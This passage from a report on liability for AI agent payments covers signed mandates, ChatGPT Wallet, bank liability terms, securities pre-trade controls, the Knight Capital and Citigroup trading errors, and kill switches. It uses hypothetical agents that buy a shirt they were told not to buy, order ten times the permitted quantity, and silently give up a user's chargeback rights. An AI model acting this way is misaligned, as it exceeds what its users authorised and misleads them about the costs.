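Under the agreement, a payment provider must refund a customer if a fraudster impersonates the provider and tricks the customer into approving a payment. The customer must report the fraud to the police and the provider. Providers must also check that the payee's name matches the account number, and online platforms that leave fraudulent content up after a warning can become liable to providers. These changes mainly concern fraud, and would not entitle a family to a refund if its agent confused two weekends. Even in fraud cases, a court may have to decide whether someone who deceives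 an AI agent has deceived the customer.

### What a signed mandate records

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to give sellers and payment providers better evidence of what a user had authorised. It records permissions in mandates that the user signs digitally. The user's device signs each mandate with a private key stored on the device, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone later changes the mandate, for example from "400" to "4,000".

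For a purchase without a person present, the protocol as Google first described it would handle the filter order like this:

1. The firm signs an intent mandate, which tells the agent to buy up to 400 filters for no more than $4,800 by Friday.
2. The agent finds a supplier, whose system returns a cart listing the products, price and terms.
3. If the cart meets the firm's conditions, the agent generates a cart mandate, which records the exact purchase.
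4. The card network and the firm's card issuer receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an agent is involved and whether a person was present.
5. The payment goes ahead, and the signed records remain available for a dispute.

When the user is present, they sign the cart itself after seeing the items and the price. This signature is much better evidence that they consented to the particular purchase, but they have to be available to sign when the agent is ready to buy.

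If the agent produces a cart with 4,000 filters, any participant that compares it with the intent mandate can see that it exceeds the limit, but the signatures don't require anyone to check. If the supplier and the issuer skip the check, the payment may still go through, though the firm can later prove what it signed.

A signature also doesn't settle what the signed words mean. A signed mandate for "400 units" could mean single filters or cartons of ten. Wagman similarly argues that a signature cannot prove that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly or was free of outside incentives. Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions for asking the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Under that condition, the agent would have had to ask the family before booking their flights, and they might have noticed the date.

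Even accurate records may also not link a charge to the user's instructions. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge, but none of their records links the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a permission that the user granted weeks earlier, and the retailer could not see that the permission did not cover this task.

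The article proposes that the provider translate each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts. For the shirt, the limits would be 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. The retailer would check them before accepting an order. This would prevent many mistakes, but it moves some of the work back to the user, who has to catch any errors in the provider's translation.

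The legal value of a signed limit depends on how the user pays. Suppose a shopper's mandate allows $48 and her agent spends $480. If she paid by debit card, proving that the agent broke the limit would help her little, because Regulation E makes consumers fully liable when someone they gave access to exceeds the authority they granted. If she paid by credit card and the store could read the mandate, the same proof might reduce her loss to $50. In the EU, she could argue that she never consented to a payment above $48, if her bank accepts mandates as a form of consent. A US business could give its bank the limit as a written restriction under Article 4A.

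### ChatGPT Wallet and the card networks

OpenAI takes a more cautious approach with ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first wallet to require a security check for every purchase and keep the user's actual card details from the agent.

A ChatGPT Wallet user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and selected card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). This creates a record of what the user authorised. The card network then supplies a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and charges the real card.

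If the filter firm's agent had needed this kind of approval, the order would have waited until someone saw the $48,000 total. Approval is less reliable for the holiday, because the family might notice the wrong dates on the review screen but could not tell from the hotel's name and price that it was 40 minutes from the beach.

Approval also weakens any later claim that the payment was unauthorised, since the user saw the total and confirmed it with a fingerprint. Users keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item, and sellers remain responsible for returns. The Wallet makes mistakes less likely, but a user who approves the wrong hotel generally has to resolve the mistake with the hotel. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. If users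 stop approving each purchase, OpenAI will need another way to show what they agreed to.

The card networks are preparing for both kinds of purchase. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa expected most early agent transactions to include a notification asking the consumer to approve them. Visa is also building spending limits and approval controls for agents. By September, Visa and Mastercard had released products for managing the risks of agents and were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

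These schemes help a card issuer recognise an agent and decide whether to approve its payment, but they don't by themselves make an unwanted purchase unauthorised. The networks' promise of zero liability covers unauthorised payments, and a token that the user registered for a particular agent is good evidence that the user let it spend. Chargebacks for goods that never arrived work as they would for any other purchase, but one for 3,600 surplus filters is much harder to justify because the supplier sent exactly what the order specified.

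Mastercard has a separate scheme, Agent Pay for Machines, in which a small firm's agent could buy a web domain or pay for hosting within a budget. Mastercard's chief product officer expects such payments to have "very high volumes, very small values", according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* Approving or disputing them one at a time would be impractical. If an agent needlessly pays two cents for each of a million data lookups, the firm loses $20,000, but no single payment is worth disputing. A cap on total spending would protect the firm far better than a right to challenge each charge.

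The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents could use cheaper payment systems instead of cards, including ones based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. An agent told to find the lowest price might save its user $3 but give up the right to a chargeback without mentioning it.

### Who should pay for an authorised mistake

Banks have responded mainly by blocking agents or making customers responsible for them. In October 2026, four of the largest US banks stopped outside agents from moving customers' money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that in November, major US banks were changing their terms to make customers fully liable for wrong transfers by AI assistants.

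Such terms can't waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. They can reduce a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer below the statutory limits, but they can't raise it above them. If a thief steals card details from an agent, the $50 and $500 limits apply regardless of the bank's terms. The terms matter more for the agent's own mistakes, where consumers probably bear the loss anyway. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' policies on liability for AI agents are unfair.

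A group of six banks called in September for an auditable record that runs from the customer's instruction to the outcome of the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such a record would help because banks often see what an agent spent but not what the customer asked for. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate liability and that the practical problem is proving what authority the user delegated.

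Better records would settle many disputes about what happened, but the parties would still need a rule for who pays. If everyone agrees that the family asked for the second weekend in June and the agent booked the first, someone still has to bear the cost of the flights.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the federal standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. But it would not expressly require a single chain of evidence linking the agent's provider, the store and the payment service, so the three records of the shirt purchase might remain separate.

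At a House hearing on 2 December, lawmakers asked payments companies who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. The payments technology company FIS pointed them to existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). Under those rules, the consumer would probably bear the loss if the agent paid by debit card.

Consumer advocates have concentrated on fraud. The National Consumer Law Center supported a 2024 bill that would have extended the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to consumers tricked into sending money, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have generally had to reimburse consumers and very small businesses for bank transfers induced by fraud, up to £85,000, and the two firms involved also split the cost. These rules show that a legislature or regulator can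 order refunds for authorised payments. Extending them to agents' honest mistakes would be harder, because a bank would have to distinguish users whose agents misunderstood them from users who changed their minds.

At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. The provider can improve the model and build in limits, whereas the bank sees only a payment with valid credentials. Wagman suggests a more flexible test, which places the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Under that test, the provider would usually pay if the agent turned 400 into 4,000, the supplier might pay if it ignored a mandate it had agreed to check, and the firm would pay if its instruction was ambiguous. The drawback is that people would have to argue about prevention costs even in small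 disputes, such as one over a $30 shirt.

The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests private rules that bind developers, sellers and banks, like those the card networks already impose on their members. Wagman doubts that an industry can write such rules fairly, because every company involved would prefer someone else to bear the loss. The card networks' history gives some support to both views, since they adopted zero liability without a law requiring it but finance such protections with fees from merchants.

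A private rule would be easiest to apply to signed limits. The provider could promise to repay whatever its agent spends above them, which would be $43,200 for the filter order, and the firm would bear the risk of mistakes within them. The provider would then have a strong reason to stop an agent before it exceeded a limit. The family with the $5,000 budget would recover nothing under this rule unless their mandate had also included the dates.

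## Limits checked before an order reaches the market

Securities law already requires brokers to block orders that exceed certain limits. Because exchanges let most completed trades stand, software has to check those limits before an order reaches the exchange. Traders call these automatic checks pre-trade controls.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed the main US rule, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in January 2010, a few months before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. EU law on algorithmic trading is more detailed, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

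### Why the duty falls on the broker

An investor normally has to send orders to a stock exchange through one of its members, many of which are brokers. Each order carries a code that identifies the member. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, explains in *Market Access* that a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its code, including orders its customers send themselves.

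Before the rule, some brokers let hedge funds and other large customers trade under the brokers' codes with little supervision. With "direct market access", a customer's orders still passed through the broker's systems, but with "sponsored access" they bypassed them. In the extreme version of sponsored access, called "naked" access, orders reached the exchange without any pre-trade checks. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) warned that a broker offering naked access might not know what its customers were trading under its code. Some brokers accepted customers' assurances that they had suitable checks.

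The SEC illustrated the danger with a program that malfunctions while sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person can't review orders at that speed, so the check has to be automatic.

The customer is a poor choice to run the only check. Checks take time, and some traders compete over millionths of a second. The customer also doesn't bear all the harm from mistaken orders, because a flood of them moves prices for everyone else, and the broker may have to pay for trades the customer can't afford. Without a rule, brokers might skip the checks too, since customers who care most about speed could move to a faster broker. Requiring every broker to run the checks removes the competitive advantage of skipping them.

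Exchange checks alone aren't enough, because an exchange sees only the orders it receives and can't tell that a customer has already used up its credit on three other exchanges. The broker can add those orders together. Exchanges still run their own checks. In the UK, for example, *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, requires trading venues to block orders with extreme prices or unusually large sizes.

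### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

A broker has market access if it can trade as a member of an exchange or as a subscriber to an alternative trading system, which is a private electronic market. A broker that operates an alternative trading system also has market access if it lets non-brokers trade there. The rule covers shares, options, exchange-traded funds, debt securities and some swaps, and it applies whether a person or a program produced the order.

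The broker must block any order that would take a customer past a preset credit limit or the broker itself past a preset capital limit. These limits apply to totals. If a broker lets a customer trade up to $1 million and the customer has already used $900,000, the broker's system should reject another order for $200,000, even if that order would be normal for the customer on another day.

The broker must also block orders that appear to be mistakes. It has to check price and size, both for each order and across orders placed within a short period, and look for duplicates. A price check might reject an offer to pay $200 for a $20 share. The duplicate check would matter more for a program like the purchasing agent that ordered 400 filters every minute.

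To enforce legal restrictions, the broker must also block orders in securities that the customer may not trade, let only authorised people use its trading systems, and report completed trades to its surveillance staff immediately.

The rule sets no figures for these limits. It requires "reasonably designed" controls and lets each broker choose limits that suit its business. A single figure would hardly work for both a pension fund and a student with $500, but this flexibility leaves customers with limited protection. If an agent orders 4,000 shares at $12 each instead of 400, and the customer can afford the $48,000, the order will probably pass every check because its price and size are ordinary. Such a mistake doesn't threaten brokers or markets, which the rule mainly protects.

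The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of its checks, so it can't let a hedge fund raise its own limits or switch them off. As a narrow exception, the broker may assign particular checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, if that customer can perform them more effectively, for instance because it knows the investor behind the order. The rule ended naked access because every order now has to pass such checks before it reaches the market.

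At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work and document the review. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's software sent millions of mistaken orders to the market. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the accident to code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

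Knight sent orders to exchanges through a program called SMARS, which broke a "parent" order, such as one for 1,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders. An old feature of SMARS, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once Knight had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg would still stop.

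In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On the eighth server, an order carrying the flag would now start Power Peg.

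Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that Knight had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information. The purchasing agent that kept ordering because it missed its supplier's confirmation had the same fault.

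Staff searched for the cause while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made things worse, because orders on those servers then started Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 of those stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

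Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, it made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, and others got a better deal.

Knight checked orders mainly before they reached SMARS, and the 212 orders were correct at that point. The SEC found no adequate check where orders left SMARS for the market, such as a comparison of what went in with what came out. Knight also limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best available quote. But this limit did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as these had, and it would not have stopped repeated orders at normal prices.

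Knight's financial limits failed because nothing enforced them. Unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits or raise automatic alarms, and its figures became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Nothing enforced the filter firm's limit of 400 either, because it was written only in the agent's instructions.

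The SEC thought simple procedures could have prevented the accident. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, or Knight could have included the error emails in its monitoring. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

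Knight's compliance work had missed the problem too. Before the rule took effect, staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed they worked and concluded that Knight complied. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the rule required him to certify that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a separate violation, although it accepted that the wording was an unintentional error. Correct wording would not have helped much, because the chief executive believed the controls complied.

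Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost in the market, to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule. The accident also left Knight struggling to meet its capital requirements, and its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO the following July. Trading firms therefore have strong reasons to check orders whatever the size of the fine, and Knight's staff thought they were already doing so.

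### The European rules

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective systems and controls, including limits that prevent mistaken orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets out the details.

Trading is algorithmic if a computer decides some feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interprets this broadly in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). If an algorithm chooses the quantity, the rules apply even if a trader approves the order. They don't apply to software that only points out an investment opportunity, unless the firm then uses an algorithm to carry out the trade. An AI agent that drafts an order for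 400 shares and waits for a person to approve it would therefore count as algorithmic trading, at least when an investment firm uses it.

Under Article 15 of the regulation, these firms need several automatic controls:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes stop unusually large orders.
- Message limits stop a program from flooding an exchange with new orders, changes and cancellations.
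- Execution throttles disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

A throttle would help the filter firm most. With a limit of five orders, its agent, which ordered 400 filters every minute, would have stopped at 2:04 a.m. with 2,000 filters on order. A trading firm must also set market and credit limits, and count each order towards its pre-trade limits as soon as it sends the order. Knight had not counted orders still waiting for a match towards its position limits.

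A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

The regulation also covers the software itself. Firms must test their algorithms away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise each launch or substantial update. Before launch, the firm must limit the number of securities and exchanges the algorithm can use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build up. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest trading and message volumes of the previous six months. A designated person must review material changes, and the firm must record who made and approved them. At Knight, these rules would have required someone to review the new code,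 though a reviewer who looked only at the code could still have missed the eighth server.

While an algorithm is trading, both the trader responsible for it and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them, and the firm must be able to cancel its open orders immediately. Every year, the firm's risk managers must assess whether its systems and controls comply with the regulation, and they must write a validation report. The report goes to internal auditors and then to senior management for approval. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for complying with the regulation.

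Like US brokers, European firms that let clients trade under their codes must check those clients' orders. The orders must pass through the provider's separate controls even if the client has its own, and only the provider may change the limits in its controls. The provider must also investigate a client before giving it access and reassess the client's systems every year. According to ESMA, the provider alone is responsible for compliance if the client is not an investment firm that MiFID II covers.

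### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the resulting basket of 349 orders was worth $444 billion.

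The trader checked only one of the figures that should have shown the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which the trader couldn't override. Most were "soft blocks", and the trader dismissed them all at once without reading them. The hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

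Citigroup's trading system rejected another seven orders and sent the rest to an algorithm designed to spread the sales over the day. Automatic controls suspended 242 of the remaining 284 orders as they were trading. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything at 9:10 a.m., 14 minutes after placing the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the loss could have been far larger if the algorithm had sent the whole order to the market at once.

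Staff assigned to monitor trading also missed the error. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders. While prices fell, the covering team called other trading desks and read the news to find out why. Another team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

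The trader reviewed this transaction twice before sending it, at the pop-up and at the final confirmation. Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard if the person expects the order to be right and the important warning is hard to find among hundreds of others. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, noted in its own *Final Notice* (2024) that traders could easily click through the alerts.

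A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk got one only 11 days after the accident. Its limit was $4 billion, about 69 times the value of the basket that the trader meant to sell. If the trader had instead added a single zero, as the filter agent did, the $580 million basket would have passed the hard block. It would have triggered only a soft warning, set at $100 million, which the trader could have dismissed. A much lower hard limit would catch more mistakes but would also block some large trades that clients want. Hard limits are therefore best at preventing disasters, and catching smaller errors still depends on someone reading a warning.

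Citigroup had also weakened an automatic control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the accident. The FCA concluded that Citigroup would have sold less if the threshold had still been 5%.

The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without testing how an order moved from one to the next. It considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly told the firm since 2018 that its trading controls were poor. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Mondo Visione's *The UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited (CGML)* (2024) reported that the combined £61.6 million was more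 than the firm had lost on the trades. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### US and EU rules compared

Both sets of rules require the firm with market access to check orders in advance, and both let it choose most of the limits. The EU rules specify much more about how the firm should build and supervise its systems.

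| | US: Rule 15c3-5 | EU: Article 17 and Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Brokers with market access, for manual and automated orders | Firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access |
| Checks on orders | Credit and capital limits, price, size and duplicates | Price, value, volume, number of messages, repeated execution, market and credit limits |
| Control over checks on clients' orders | The broker, except for some checks it may assign to another registered broker | The access provider, even if a third party supplies the tools |
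| Software testing | No detailed procedure, but the SEC faulted Knight for lacking safeguards on new code | Separate test environment, authorised launches and annual stress tests |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring by the trader and an independent team, with alerts within five seconds |
| Annual check | Documented review and the chief executive's certificate | Validation report, internal audit and senior management's approval |

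The US rule covers more kinds of orders because it applies whether or not an algorithm was involved. In Europe, a firm that trades only manually does not need the Article 15 controls, though ESMA still expects it to have some way to stop mistaken orders. Citigroup's trader typed the wrong number by hand, but the UK's algorithmic trading rules applied because an algorithm then carried out the order.

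More detailed rules don't guarantee better limits. Citigroup had the maximum order value that the regulation required, but had set it at $2 billion for each stock in the basket. Still, detail can help a firm find which controls it lacks. Knight's staff listed the controls they already had, whereas a firm that goes through Article 15 one control at a time has to explain why it has no throttle, for example. ESMA expects the firm to include that explanation in its annual self-assessment.

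### What firms still get wrong

More than a decade after Knight's accident, US brokers make some of the same mistakes, which FINRA lists in *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 findings. Some firms set limits that are unreasonable for their business or can't show why they chose them. Others exempt certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight's price cap exempted orders for the opening auction. FINRA also found firms that ran several control systems without considering a customer's activity across all of them.

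Firms also raise limits during the day without proper approval and fail to return them to their earlier level, as Citigroup did with its 15% threshold. FINRA recommends automatic resets and regular tests of whether they work. Both would suit purchasing agents too. If the filter firm raised its agent's limit to 5,000 for one large project, an automatic reset to 400 the next day would protect the firm better than a manager's promise to lower it.

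Another common mistake is relying on an exchange's or software vendor's controls without understanding how they work. Some brokers even let an exchange set the limits for their orders. ESMA tells European firms not to depend solely on an exchange's controls. An exchange can set a sensible maximum for the market as a whole, but it doesn't know how much a particular broker can afford to lose.

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators in Europe reviewed pre-trade controls to follow up on the market fall that Citigroup's error had set off in the Nordic countries and elsewhere. Most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. In its briefing, ESMA now treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A block doesn't count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders must not evade a hard block by splitting a large order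 into smaller ones.

ESMA also addresses the fault that caused Knight's losses. It expects firms to check parent orders, individual child orders and the running total of the child orders, so that an algorithm can't keep buying after it has filled the parent order. For soft blocks, it recommends making traders take an active step before proceeding, such as re-entering the order's details. A trader who had to type in $444 billion would probably have stopped. FINRA suggests that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review their reasons. This should discourage automatic clicking, but the review may come too late to stop a particular trade.

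The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found shortcomings in governance, testing, deployment and surveillance for market abuse, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA multi-firm review findings of algorithmic trading controls under MiFID* (2025) reported that self-assessments had improved but some policies were out of date or incomplete. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had obtained attestations, or formal assurances about meeting the requirements, from two firms. Knight's certificate is a reason not to rely too heavily on such assurances unless someone also tests the controls.

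AI can make limits harder to set. ESMA notes that some traders use generative AI and other machine-learning models to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. When firms set their limits, ESMA wants them to consider the full range of signals a model might produce. A check on the order itself can block an order for 4,000 shares even if nobody can explain the signal behind it.

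Testing is harder, because a model can change after a firm has approved it. ESMA suggests firms consider new tests after they retrain a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. If an outside supplier runs the algorithm, the trading firm should still be able to inspect its records and suspend it without the supplier's consent. A firm that rents a general-purpose AI model can easily switch it off, but may struggle to find out what the supplier changed in the latest update.

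## Kill switches and what they can stop

A kill switch halts an automated system at once and cancels its open orders. It has to do both, because a program that is still running may resend cancelled orders a second later, and orders already on the exchange can still become trades after the program halts. Trading firms need a kill switch for errors that their pre-trade controls miss.

Several other measures are easy to confuse with a kill switch. A rate limit slows a program but leaves it running. A trading halt stops all trading in a share or a whole market, including by firms whose own software is working properly. A firm can also withdraw a program's credentials, such as its password or card, but orders it has already sent may remain open. Reversing a trade undoes a completed deal, which usually requires the other side's consent or a legal ground such as mistake.

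| Measure | New orders | Open orders | Completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Fewer get through | Stay open | Stand |
| Trading halt | Nobody can trade | Usually wait or lapse | Stand |
| Withdrawal of credentials | Stop | May stay open | Stand |
| Kill switch | Stop | End | Stand |
| Reversal | Continue | Stay open | End |

### The European duty to cancel

Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on every exchange it uses. This includes orders from its clients. If the firm has bought 1,500 of the 4,000 shares it offered to buy, it can cancel the order for the other 2,500, but it still owns the 1,500.

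The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise it could stop one faulty program only by cancelling all its orders. Knight Capital had a similar problem during its 2012 accident. According to the SEC, the unwanted shares accumulated in an account that mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from.

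ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures rather than a single switch, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all of the firm's orders or any subset of them. A firm whose trading desks each had to agree before anyone could cancel orders would presumably not meet this requirement.

Article 12 covers only cancellation. Article 14 of the same regulation requires the firm to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and a policy on when to use the kill function, and to test these arrangements every year. The annual stress test also covers the kill function, which is sensible because a runaway program may be overloading the systems needed to send the cancellations.

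### When the exchange steps in

A firm's own switch can fail along with the rest of its systems, so exchanges need one as well. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's open orders in these situations:

- The member asks for help because it is technically unable to delete its own orders.
- The order book contains duplicate orders sent by mistake.
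- The exchange or a regulator has suspended the member.

The exchange can suspend a member on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator or a clearing member (a firm that guarantees others' trades). It has a separate power to cancel orders, because a suspended firm's existing orders could otherwise still trade.

The regulation also requires exchanges to be able to cancel completed trades, but only when the exchange's own trading system or volatility controls malfunction. This requirement does not cover errors caused by a member's faulty program, though an exchange's own rules may allow it to cancel those trades too.

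European exchanges must also have automatic mechanisms that halt or constrain trading when prices become too volatile. In the US, all stock trading generally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops for the rest of the day. A halt gives people time to think, but they still have to find the faulty program, which can otherwise carry on when trading resumes. A faulty program may also not trigger a halt. Knight's program was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so its effects on an index would have largely cancelled out.

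### What US regulators expect

The SEC's market access rule does not mention kill switches, but it does prevent brokers from using fast cancellation as a substitute for pre-trade checks. Some "chase and cancel" controls let an excessive order reach the exchange and then immediately send a cancellation. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that this does not comply, since the order might trade before the cancellation arrives.

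The rule's general requirement of "reasonably designed" controls still covers stopping a faulty system. The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt its order router, SMARS, and no clear guidance for technicians on when to disconnect it. Knight already had automatic stops elsewhere, but they did not apply to SMARS. Certain strategies in one trading group shut down when losses passed a limit, and after its 2011 accident with test data, Knight changed the quoting system involved to stop after a single trade.

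FINRA's *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*, a 2015 notice, suggests that firms be able to disable an algorithm quickly "with a minimal number of steps". FINRA warns that following this advice would not necessarily satisfy a firm's legal duties. It also asks highly automated firms which controls, "such as kill switches", they use against misbehaving algorithms. But the market access section of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the 2015 notice only as a resource and does not mention kill switches. A US broker without a kill switch therefore breaks no specific rule, but after Knight it would struggle to show that its controls were reasonable.

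The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, came closer to imposing a specific duty. Its *Regulation Automated Trading*, proposed in December 2015, would have required trading firms, their brokers and exchanges to have risk controls, including systems that could disengage an algorithm and cancel its open orders.

The industry objected mainly to other parts of the proposal. It would have required some trading firms to register even though they held no customers' money, and to give the CFTC their source code without a subpoena. Critics also thought the controls would overlap and a fixed list of controls would suit some firms badly. A revised version in 2016 cut the levels of control from three to two, but the critics still opposed it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records a 3–2 vote to drop the plan.

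The CFTC instead adopted three broad principles, published in its *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). According to the CFTC's *Release Number 8331-20*, exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly report significant disruptions. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* notes that the CFTC cited a kill switch at the exchange operator CME as an existing practice consistent with the principles. An exchange can use a kill switch to comply, but the principles don't specifically require one.

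The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the earlier proposal would have frozen a list of controls drawn up in 2015, while futures volumes had since grown by more than 50%. That is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to a duty like Article 12, which requires that the orders be cancelled and leaves the method to the firm. The duty stays the same even if the firm replaces all of its software.

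### What stopping Knight sooner would have saved

Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trading, an average of roughly $10 million a minute. Its unwanted positions, counting both purchases and sales, reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $148 million a minute.

| Trading stops after | Loss | Saving | Unwanted positions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $148 million |
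| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $739 million |
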